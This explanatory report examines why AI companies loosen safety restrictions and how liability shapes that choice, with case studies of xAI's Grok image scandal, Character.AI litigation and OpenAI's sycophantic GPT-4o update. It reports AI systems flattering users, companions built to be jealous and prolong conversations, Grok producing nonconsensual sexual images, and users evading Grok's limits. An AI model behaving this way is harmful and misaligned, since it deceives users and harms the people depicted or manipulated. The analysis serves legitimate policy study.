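# Commercial incentives to relax AI safety restrictions and the controls that limit company liability

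## Why a company would loosen a restriction, and what it then risks

Companies that sell artificial intelligence decide what their systems will refuse to do, how much the systems may do without a person's approval, and how they talk to users. These safety decisions also affect sales. A chatbot (a program that converses by generating replies) can win customers because it answers requests that a rival's product refuses, or because it behaves like a friend. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to Pew surveys cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

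When a company loosens a restriction and somebody gets hurt, the company, a business customer, an insurer or the injured person can end up paying for the harm. Who pays affects how much reason the company has to be careful. American courts have only begun to settle who pays for harm caused by AI products.

### Five terms, and a climbing gym

A restriction is a limit that a company puts on what its product will do or who may use it. For example, a climbing gym might bar children under ten from the high wall, and an AI company might have its image generator refuse to make sexual pictures of real people. A safety control is a measure meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as having an instructor check each climber's knot. Common safety controls in AI products are filters, age checks, human approval before an action, and monitoring. A liability control reduces what the company pays for harm but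 may not reduce the harm itself. A gym's waiver, for example, can limit what the gym owes an injured climber without making the climb any safer. Other liability controls include disclaimers, caps on damages, insurance, and arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

The control environment is harder to see from outside. It consists of the people, authority, rules and records that determine whether a company's controls work in practice. At the gym, it includes whether a junior instructor who finds a frayed rope on a busy Saturday can close the wall without phoning the owner, and whether anyone records the problem. The stated posture is what the company tells users, customers, investors and regulators about how restricted and how safe its product is. If the gym says it inspects every rope daily but staff inspect only on Mondays, it has a legal problem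 even if no one has fallen.

### What a looser product can earn

A less restricted product attracts users whose requests other products refuse. xAI, for example, marketed the image generator in its chatbot Grok as less restricted than its rivals. A company can charge for the looser mode or use it to stand out from otherwise similar products. Fewer refusals also mean that fewer users give up halfway through a task and try a competitor.

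Customers pay for a more autonomous product because it saves them time. An AI agent completes a task on a computer instead of only describing how to do it, and a self-driving car does the driving. The seller can then set its price by comparison with the wages of a worker who does the same job. Each approval step the company removes makes the product more convenient but also removes a chance for a person to catch a mistake.

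A user who feels attached to a companion chatbot has a reason to come back and keep subscribing. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these products as offering unlimited access to emotional support, entertainment and intimacy. JCOTS lists design features that researchers associate with emotional harm, including flattery, humanlike presentation and techniques that prolong a conversation. A product team might choose the same features to raise usage. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion service Character.AI, after her teenage son's suicide. She alleged that the company collected monthly fees and used her son's personal data to hold his attention and so obtain more data. The company asked the court to dismiss all her claims on free-speech grounds.

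Outsiders mostly have to guess how much extra money looser restrictions bring in, since a company has little reason to publish its revenue by content setting or tone of voice. Pressure from rivals is easier to observe. In *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Axios reported that Anthropic, a developer with a reputation for caution, had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Anthropic had also refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of them, and hours later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own deal for classified networks. A company that expects a rival to step in can conclude that refusing would lose it the contract and prevent nothing. That is sometimes true, but refusing does prevent some harm if the rival's version comes later or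 has better controls.

### The case for loosening

Some restrictions are bad. A nurse who asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, or a novelist who needs a convincing poisoning, can run into a filter meant for somebody else. The refusal leaves them without help and probably protects nobody. Companies have a reason to refuse too much, because one harmful answer can end up in a newspaper or a legal complaint, while users who get a useless refusal mostly just leave. So a company that relaxes a filter may be correcting an error, and earning money from the correction doesn't count against it.

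Approval steps can also be less effective than they look, because someone who has to click "allow" forty times an hour has probably stopped reading the requests by the tenth.

Another reason to loosen a restriction is that adults have a claim to decide for themselves. JCOTS recommended new legislation on chatbots but also made user choice one of its six principles. It proposes that companies ship restrictive defaults and let users opt in to features such as romantic conversation. The Congressional Research Service cites studies in which users typically report good experiences, including less loneliness, though it adds that much of the evidence comes from short-term studies or from the companies themselves.

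The argument from choice applies only to people who chose to take the risk. An adult who opts in to erotic chat accepts a risk to himself, but a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image generator has not accepted any risk, and neither has the driver in the lane next to a self-driving car. A fourteen-year-old who ticks a box marked "18 or over" has made a choice of a kind, but few people would hold him to it. Much of the disagreement about particular products is about which of these people are harmed, and the case for loosening a restriction is strongest when the person harmed is a consenting adult.

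### Commercial reasons to hold back

Apple and Google run the main app stores and set the rules for what they carry, so a company that loosens its restrictions too far can lose access to most phones. Investors may treat many pending lawsuits as a debt of unknown size. A bank or hospital that builds a service on another company's model has to answer to its own customers for whatever the model produces, so it will often prefer a more cautious supplier.

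A company's business partners may also face liability. The judge in the Garcia case allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google contributed technology to Character.AI and took a substantial part in integrating it. Google responded that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), the law professor Eric Goldman warned that under the judge's reasoning, anyone who supplies a model for another firm's product could be strictly liable for the harm that product does. If he is right, suppliers have a strong reason to care which restrictions their customers loosen.

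Keeping a restriction can also attract customers. Axios reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon. That is one episode over a few days, and downloads aren't revenue, but it suggests that the looser company doesn't always win customers. A scandal can also lead to new laws for the whole industry. In an Ipsos survey that JCOTS cites, 60% of Americans favored government regulation to keep AI outputs from causing harm. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws in 2026 by the end of July.

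These commercial pressures depend more on publicity than on harm. App store reviewers hear about a fake nude of a celebrity within hours, but they may never hear about emotional dependence that builds in a user over a year. A lawsuit is the main outside pressure on a company over that kind of harm.

### How a company becomes liable

The main legal routes appear together in the Garcia case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go forward. She had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so her ruling helps show which claims a court will hear but does not decide who was right. Character.AI has since settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*).

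A company is negligent if it owed people reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused harm as a result. The judge found a duty of care because the defendants had released the app to the public, creating a foreseeable risk that they could control.

A design-defect claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. The plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, even if it worked as intended. Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, so the judge counted Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection when the alleged defect is a chatbot's warmth, which is a design choice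 but is also expressed in words, and a much weaker one when the defect is a missing age check.

The failure-to-warn claim is simpler. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge found that enough to let the claim proceed.

A deceptive practice is a misleading claim to consumers, so a company's stated position on safety matters most here. Regulators and state attorneys general can punish such claims, generally without tracing an injury to a particular person. Garcia alleged deception over characters with labels such as "Therapist" and characters that insisted they were real people. Goldman thinks both are part of the fiction, not the marketing. New Mexico's attorney general won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its social media platforms, according to JCOTS.

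Lawyers tend to plead several of these claims at once. One wrongful-death suit against OpenAI combines strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), negligence, failure to warn and California's unfair-competition law, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court has grouped twelve ChatGPT cases together. Stan counted more than twenty suits pending against OpenAI by June 2026.

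### The usual defences

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has protected websites from suits over their users' posts for decades. But a chatbot composes its own replies, and it is an open question whether those count as information someone else provided.

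The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in chatbot cases frame their claims around design and duty of care, and judges then decide them without discussing Section 230. This narrower account seems closer to the record than Stan's claim that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. Defendants have sometimes avoided the statute too. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT that tied him to embezzlement, the company left Section 230 out of its defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* interprets this as prudence, since OpenAI could win on ordinary defamation law without risking a ruling that might strip the protection from everyone.

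The second defence is free speech. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out the motion in which Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot produced. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech. No higher court settled the point in that case.

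A company can also blame the user. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A woman whose husband died in the attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. Autonomy complicates this defence, because the user of an agent may not know what it is doing. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that under the main US hacking law a person, never the AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer. The technology-policy site Techdirt pointed out that it is hard to determine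 which person that is.

The last defence is causation, because a plaintiff has to show that the product caused this particular injury, and people in a crisis usually have other troubles. JCOTS found growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm, but little evidence that it causes such harm across a population. The lack of causal evidence helps defendants, although a plaintiff with the full chat log has better evidence than most people who sue over a product.

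Both liability controls and safety work can help a company defend itself in court. OpenAI won the Walters case partly because its disclaimers led the Georgia court to find that no reasonable person could have taken ChatGPT's output as a statement of fact. The court also treated OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false statements as evidence that it hadn't been negligent. But a company can't count on the same result elsewhere. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over Google's Bard chatbot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That case is at an earlier stage, before any exchange of evidence, and Google may still win.

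### When a safety control pays for itself

Suppose a company loosens a restriction, and the looser mode causes $400 million of harm a year. A control that costs $40 million a year would prevent 80% of that harm, or $320 million. After its cost, the control would save society as a whole $280 million a year.

The control costs $40 million and prevents $320 million of harm, but the company counts only the harm it would pay for. Suppose that share is 25%, because many injured people never sue, some can't prove causation, and others settle for small sums. The control then saves the company $80 million and is worth buying. If contract terms, insurance or insolvency cut the share to 5%, the control saves the company only $16 million. A company that considers only its own finances will then not buy the control, even though it would still prevent $320 million of harm.

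| Company's share of the harm | What the control saves the company | Net result after the $40 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $320 million | $280 million gain |
| 25% | $80 million | $40 million gain |
| 12.5% | $40 million | break-even |
| 5% | $16 million | $24 million loss |

Liability deters harm by giving a company a financial reason to prevent it, and that reason weakens as the company's share of the cost of that harm falls. Lost sales give the company a reason to relax the control. If the control also drives away customers worth $40 million a year in profit, its total cost to the company rises to $80 million, and a company that bears 25% of the cost of the harm would only break even.

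In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of one way the share shrinks. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what a court might award against it. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way.

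In his model, x is what an injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any accident but has assets y smaller than L minimizes x + p(x)y instead. At the best level for society, the last dollar of care cuts the expected loss by exactly a dollar. The injurer stops spending before that point because he counts only the part of the loss he can pay.

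The invented company fits this if its $400 million is an average. Say there is a 10% chance each year of a $4 billion disaster, and the company is worth $200 million. The most it can lose is $200 million, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. The control cuts the chance of disaster to 2% and the expected loss to $4 million, which saves the company $16 million a year, the same as in the 5% case. A company worth $200 million is judgment-proof here only because the disaster is so large, and much larger companies are in the same position against larger disasters. A rich developer can pay whatever a court awards for everyday harms, and its share of those is more likely to shrink because contracts limit its liability, causation isn't proven or people never sue.

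Shavell drew a second conclusion, about whether to run the risk at all. His example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, just because the most it can lose is the $100 million. In the invented case, suppose the looser mode earns $100 million a year before any of these costs. A company that paid for all the harm would face $40 million for the control and $80 million for the harm that remained, and would drop the mode. At a 5% share it skips the control, pays $20 million and keeps $80 million. (This leaves out whatever the mode is worth to its users beyond what they pay, which could be a lot.)

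Negligence rewards care more than strict liability does, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Shavell showed that injurers with limited assets start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence. If a court would accept the $40 million control as proper care, buying it removes the company's whole expected bill instead of 80% of it. The break-even share then drops from 12.5% to 10%, so at 5% the company still doesn't buy the control.

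Shavell examined the possible remedies and found a drawback in each. Insurance restores the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and sets the premium to match. If the insurer can't observe this, a company with full compulsory cover takes no care at all in his model. When insurance is voluntary, judgment-proof parties tend to buy too little, because a man with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of his premium on losses he would never have paid. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such rules may keep out parties whose activity is worthwhile. Courts can extend liability to a richer party with some control over the injurer, which bears on Google's position in the Garcia case. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on the company's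 ability to pay, but it works only as well as the regulator understands the product. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots, so regulators and insurers depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

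## Grok: an image generator sold as less restricted

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when rivals such as OpenAI were already several years ahead. The company advertised its chatbot, Grok, partly as willing to answer questions that other chatbots refused. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Virginia's attorney general quoted an early promise that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems," according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

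Musk's AI company, xAI, took over his social network, X (formerly Twitter), in March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it was still xAI when the image scandal began.

### Spicy, Unhinged and Ani

xAI gave its looser settings names and sold them as features. "Spicy" mode lets the image generator, Grok Imagine, make sexual pictures, and "Unhinged" mode gives the voice chatbot a harsher manner. In March 2026 Musk said that Grok Imagine allows whatever an R-rated movie allows, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. He had earlier described the American limit as nudity above the waist, for imaginary adults only.

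An adult who asks for a topless picture of an invented adult harms no third person, so that limit is defensible, but it is harder to enforce than a ban on all sexual pictures. Under a total ban, the generator only has to recognize that a picture is sexual, while a generator that permits invented adults also has to determine whether the person shown is real and whether she is an adult. If she is real, it also has to establish whether she agreed, which can't be determined from a photograph. Virginia says in its lawsuit that most major developers designed their products not to make sexualized images at all.

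In 2025 xAI also released Ani, a companion chatbot drawn as an anime character in a black dress and lace choker. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quoted xAI's instructions for the chatbot. Ani was to be extremely jealous, swear when jealous, and expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION." The instructions for another companion called for a connection that would leave users "breathless and wanting more right now." If a conversation stalled, one companion was to ask a fun question or tell a random story.

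These instructions fit the way Musk measured success. Two people told the Post that he repeatedly championed in meetings a metric called "user active seconds," which tracked how long people spent conversing with Grok. The metric rises whether a user is enjoying a conversation or struggling to end it, so a team that has to raise it has a reason to write a jealous character, regardless of how the jealousy affects lonely users.

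### How xAI changed its rules on sexual material

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents. They reported that in spring 2025 the team that helps train Grok received a waiver asking its members to agree to work with sexual, violent and disturbing content. Human resources later sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Team members were soon listening to users' sexual conversations with Grok, including some from the chatbot in Tesla cars.

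This team oversees hundreds of workers, whom xAI calls AI tutors, who label Grok's outputs so that xAI can improve later ones. xAI originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. That had changed by summer 2025, according to two people, and one worker on the image generator understood that labeling AI-made nudes of people was now fine. Without the earlier restriction on what the model learned, xAI depended more on filters to catch requests that the model had become better at fulfilling.

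Starting in spring 2025, the same worker often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated from memory that Grok carried out about 90% of them. X's users were complaining publicly by June, when a post on the subject drew more than 27 million views. xAI therefore had at least half a year's notice before it made the tool much easier to access.

### Who could have stopped it

xAI's AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The figure is striking but easy to misread. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and X had safety teams of its own. A small group of senior leaders also oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior. Three of them announced their departures in early December 2025, the month in which xAI put image editing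 into X.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told the Post. X typically detected child sexual abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images. Its existing filters could not handle the new images, because a picture that Grok had just edited would not automatically match anything in the database. The safety teams also found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact.

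A small safety team can do good work if its members can delay a launch. According to the Post's sources, people saw the danger and raised it but lacked either the authority to act or a way to reach someone who had it. X and xAI had shared an owner since March 2025, so management could have fixed this by naming one person to decide. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whose photographs Grok sexualized at users' request, said Musk was closely involved in Grok's programming and could stop the abuse by himself. She was in a custody dispute with him at the time, so her account calls for some caution, but the employees also described him as constantly present at the company.

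Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. After the scandal, xAI began recruiting for its safety team, including someone to build models that detect abuse and threats to children.

### Eleven days of images

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes a lawsuit over this feature by the founder of MuslimGirl.com, who had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. According to her complaint, several accounts asked Grok for sexual versions, and Grok posted pictures of her in lingerie and without the hijab. She alleges that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible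 to everyone else.

X users could generate images and share them in the same place, whereas older image tools leave users to find somewhere to publish the results. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said having both on one platform let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 through January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general cited a separate analysis of 20,000 Grok images made between Christmas and New Year's, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing.

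Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." His denial covers only naked images, while the Center's estimate covers all sexualized ones. Many of the pictures behind the scandal showed real women in tiny bikinis or sexual poses. The 23,000 could include sexualized pictures of clothed children, which would not contradict Musk's statement.

Musk also said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He attributed exceptions to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which he said the company would fix immediately. Some users did trade such tricks, but the requests Al-Khatahtbeh describes were ordinary comments under a photograph. If the 90% estimate from inside xAI is anywhere near right, hacking explains little.

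Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December, according to the market-research firm Sensor Tower. The app rose into the top ten of Apple's ranking of free apps, where it had once been dozens of places below ChatGPT. Musk celebrated the rankings on X while the criticism mounted.

The undressing feature presumably drew some users to the app, but the comparison doesn't measure how many. Musk was also promoting a new model during those weeks, and the scandal was so widely reported that it would have brought in curious people with no interest in fake nudes. By these figures, the worst publicity in the product's history did not drive customers away in the short run, so xAI could not rely on a drop in downloads as a sign that something had gone wrong.

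### The January restrictions

xAI and X tightened the tool in stages. As the backlash grew, and Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, Grok stopped letting nonpaying users generate or edit images. Virginia's lawsuit says the change "simply made that generation profitable." A paywall does have some value as a safety control, since it reduces the number of people with access and a payment record makes an abuser easier to identify. It doesn't alter what a paying customer can make.

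X then announced that it would stop users from making images that put real people in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothes, but only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal." xAI was to apply the same block in the Grok app. Post reporters later found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app. This doesn't by itself prove that the company broke its promise, which covered only places where the images were illegal. But a reader in Ohio would have had to research the law to learn whether the block protected her.

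Reuters also got sexualized pictures from Grok, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the limits were circulating publicly.

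None of these tests measured how often the restrictions worked. A reporter needs only a few successes for a story, so the new limits could have prevented most of the abuse and still failed every test. xAI would know how many such requests it received and refused before and after January, which would settle the question.

Apple, which could act faster than any regulator, reportedly threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

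### Three accounts of the same risk

X and its parent companies have described Grok's risks to European regulators, the public and investors in ways that are hard to reconcile.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to identify, analyze and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the three annual risk reports X had produced under the law. None mentioned Grok as a potential risk, even though it was built into X. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but judged that its controls were managing the problem and classed the material's spread as a "low risk item." The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with children's access to X, and much less with what adults might do with pictures of children.

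Vergnolle considered how the two services fit together and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. X might answer that Grok belonged to a different company. Vergnolle's argument is persuasive for the version of Grok that replies inside X, which users see as a feature of the network, but less so for the separate app and website.

The company has publicly attributed abuse of Grok to bad users. In November 2026 it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent," said that neither such content nor nonconsensual explicit images of real people had any place in Grok, and said that it adjusted its protections as abusers changed tactics.

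SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that features such as Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes could lead to enforcement actions, lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it could sell its products. It said Spicy mode presented "heightened risks," including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery, as quoted in MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also disclosed investigations and proposed class actions over allegations that Grok had made sexualized images of minors.

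Part of the difference may be timing, since SpaceX wrote its prospectus after the scandal. The legal incentives also differ. Investors can sue a company selling shares if it leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers include every risk they can think of. A platform that reports a serious risk under the Digital Services Act must then address it, which costs money. X did not treat Grok as a risk in those reports despite two warnings. Its own safety staff had raised the danger internally, and the Commission sent X questions about Grok on September 19, 2025, according to IT-Online, about three months before the image tools reached X.

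SpaceX also recorded a litigation reserve of about $530 million. Only part of the reserve covers Grok, although Clubic attributed all of it to Grok, so it isn't an estimate of what the images will cost. Even the full amount would be small for the parent company. Selling the 555,555,555 shares on offer at the expected price of $135 would raise about $75 billion, and the reserve is 0.7% of that. As a separate company, xAI might have been unable to pay a very large award, but this is less of a concern if the courts let plaintiffs collect from SpaceX.

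According to the same prospectus, Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after the sale, and the company would rely on exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. Shareholders who dislike the risk of Spicy mode can't outvote him, though they can sell their shares.

### Where the American cases stand

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted early, opening an investigation in January 2026. On January 16, he ordered xAI to stop creating or facilitating sexually explicit images of children and of people who had not consented, and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing in response. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the company had used Spicy mode as a marketing point.

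Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to promote a lagging product, and that for them "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." It cites published instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Those instructions might be a fair way to avoid needless refusals in a text conversation, but in an image generator that permits nudity, they give users the benefit of the doubt at the expense of the people depicted.

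xAI's openness about its marketing complicates a deception claim, since nobody could think that Spicy mode was a cautious product. The stronger part of Virginia's case is probably the specific assurances. The state says X made false or misleading statements in January about preventing edits of real people in revealing clothes, while users could still produce such images through the separate app and website. A court will have to compare the exact wording, including the phrase about jurisdictions, with what the tools did on the days in question.

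Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, so the total will depend mainly on how violations are counted. A thousand violations would cost $2.5 million, which a company of this size could treat as a minor expense, while a million would cost $2.5 billion.

Several private cases are also pending. Al-Khatahtbeh filed hers in federal court in California on November 18. Mullick (2026), in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*, reported in August that a Wyoming woman had joined a suit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from her childhood photograph. A proposed class action in California also alleges that xAI feeds such images back into Grok's training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has found this to be true, but if it is, xAI would find it hard to argue that users made the images against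 its wishes. The company may also invoke Section 230, though plaintiffs can reply that Grok itself made and posted the images.

The company has sued some of its users in turn. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported one such case in July, against a man who had made sexualized images of adults and children. By late November there were at least three in federal court. These suits may deter abusers, and the people who type these requests deserve much of the blame. But the suits also support the company's position that users are responsible, so they are partly a liability control.

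### Britain, France and the European Union

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom (2026) therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, though it could examine whether that service needed age checks for pornography. Ofcom could investigate if somebody altered a woman's picture on X, but could not examine how the separate app made the same picture. Britain's data-protection regulator opened its own investigation into both X and xAI on February 3. Three days later, it became a crime in Britain to create such images or ask for them.

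According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom planned a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X, but this fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence and would issue a provisional notice only if it found reasonable grounds to believe that X had failed in its duties. It promised another update before the end of 2026. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

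Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing xAI in the High Court in London. She says that after she criticized Musk, users had Grok make manipulated images of her, including a video of her being chloroformed. Her claim, filed in June, alleges misuse of private information and breach of data-protection law. She also wants an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" against such images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). xAI could pay damages without changing Grok, but the order would require a working safety control for images of at least one person.

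In France, Paris prosecutors had been conducting a criminal investigation into alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data at X. In May they handed the case to investigating judges after Musk failed to appear for questioning on April 20. They asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Being placed under formal investigation makes someone a formal suspect but is not a finding of guilt. Vergnolle points to a Le Monde report that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. This is the most direct official accusation of a commercial motive, but it remains a suspicion. Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal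 investigation in a book due in September, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened its Grok case on January 26. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, and whether X sent it a risk report beforehand. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* stated that X had not assessed these risks. The case was still open in early December.

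An earlier case against X suggests how long the rest may take. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation, partly over the blue checkmarks on its accounts. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in that case. X and the department could oppose any penalty over Grok in the same way.

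On December 2, 2026, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply under the AI Act. The ban applies to the tools themselves, whereas the Digital Services Act applies to Grok through its connection to X. Vergnolle doubts that another prohibition is the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce existing rules. She is right that enforcement has been delayed, but the ban fills a gap, because someone can make a fake nude in a standalone app and send it to a victim's classmates without using X.

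## ChatGPT: warmer models, safety claims and the cancelled adult mode

xAI advertised Grok as the chatbot with fewer limits, while OpenAI has mostly presented ChatGPT as useful and safe. Much of OpenAI's legal trouble comes from the way ChatGPT talks to people. In May 2024 the company released GPT-4o, a model that handled text, images and sound and became known for its warmth. It also agreed with its users a great deal, including some who badly needed somebody to disagree with them.

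### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. A developer can cause it unintentionally. After a language model has learned to write from a huge body of text, the developer scores its replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score depends partly on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, and users tend to approve of praise, this training makes the model praise them more.

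Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a restaurant that will obviously fail. In this invented example, an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. The honest reply wins 9.25 to 8.25 if approval counts a quarter as much as quality, but loses 15 to 13 if the two count equally. The replies tie when approval counts half as much as quality. A company can therefore make its model flattering just by giving more weight to customer approval, which is good practice in most businesses.

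### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later, after users posted examples of ChatGPT praising foolish and dangerous plans. In its first explanation, on April 29, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous," an admission that the Florida Attorney General's Office later used against the company in its *Complaint* (2026).

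OpenAI gave a second, fuller explanation on May 2. It had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

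The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the trial had also measured return visits. OpenAI had compared several versions, and people who used the one staff called HH were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried HH and found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but the company chose it anyway.

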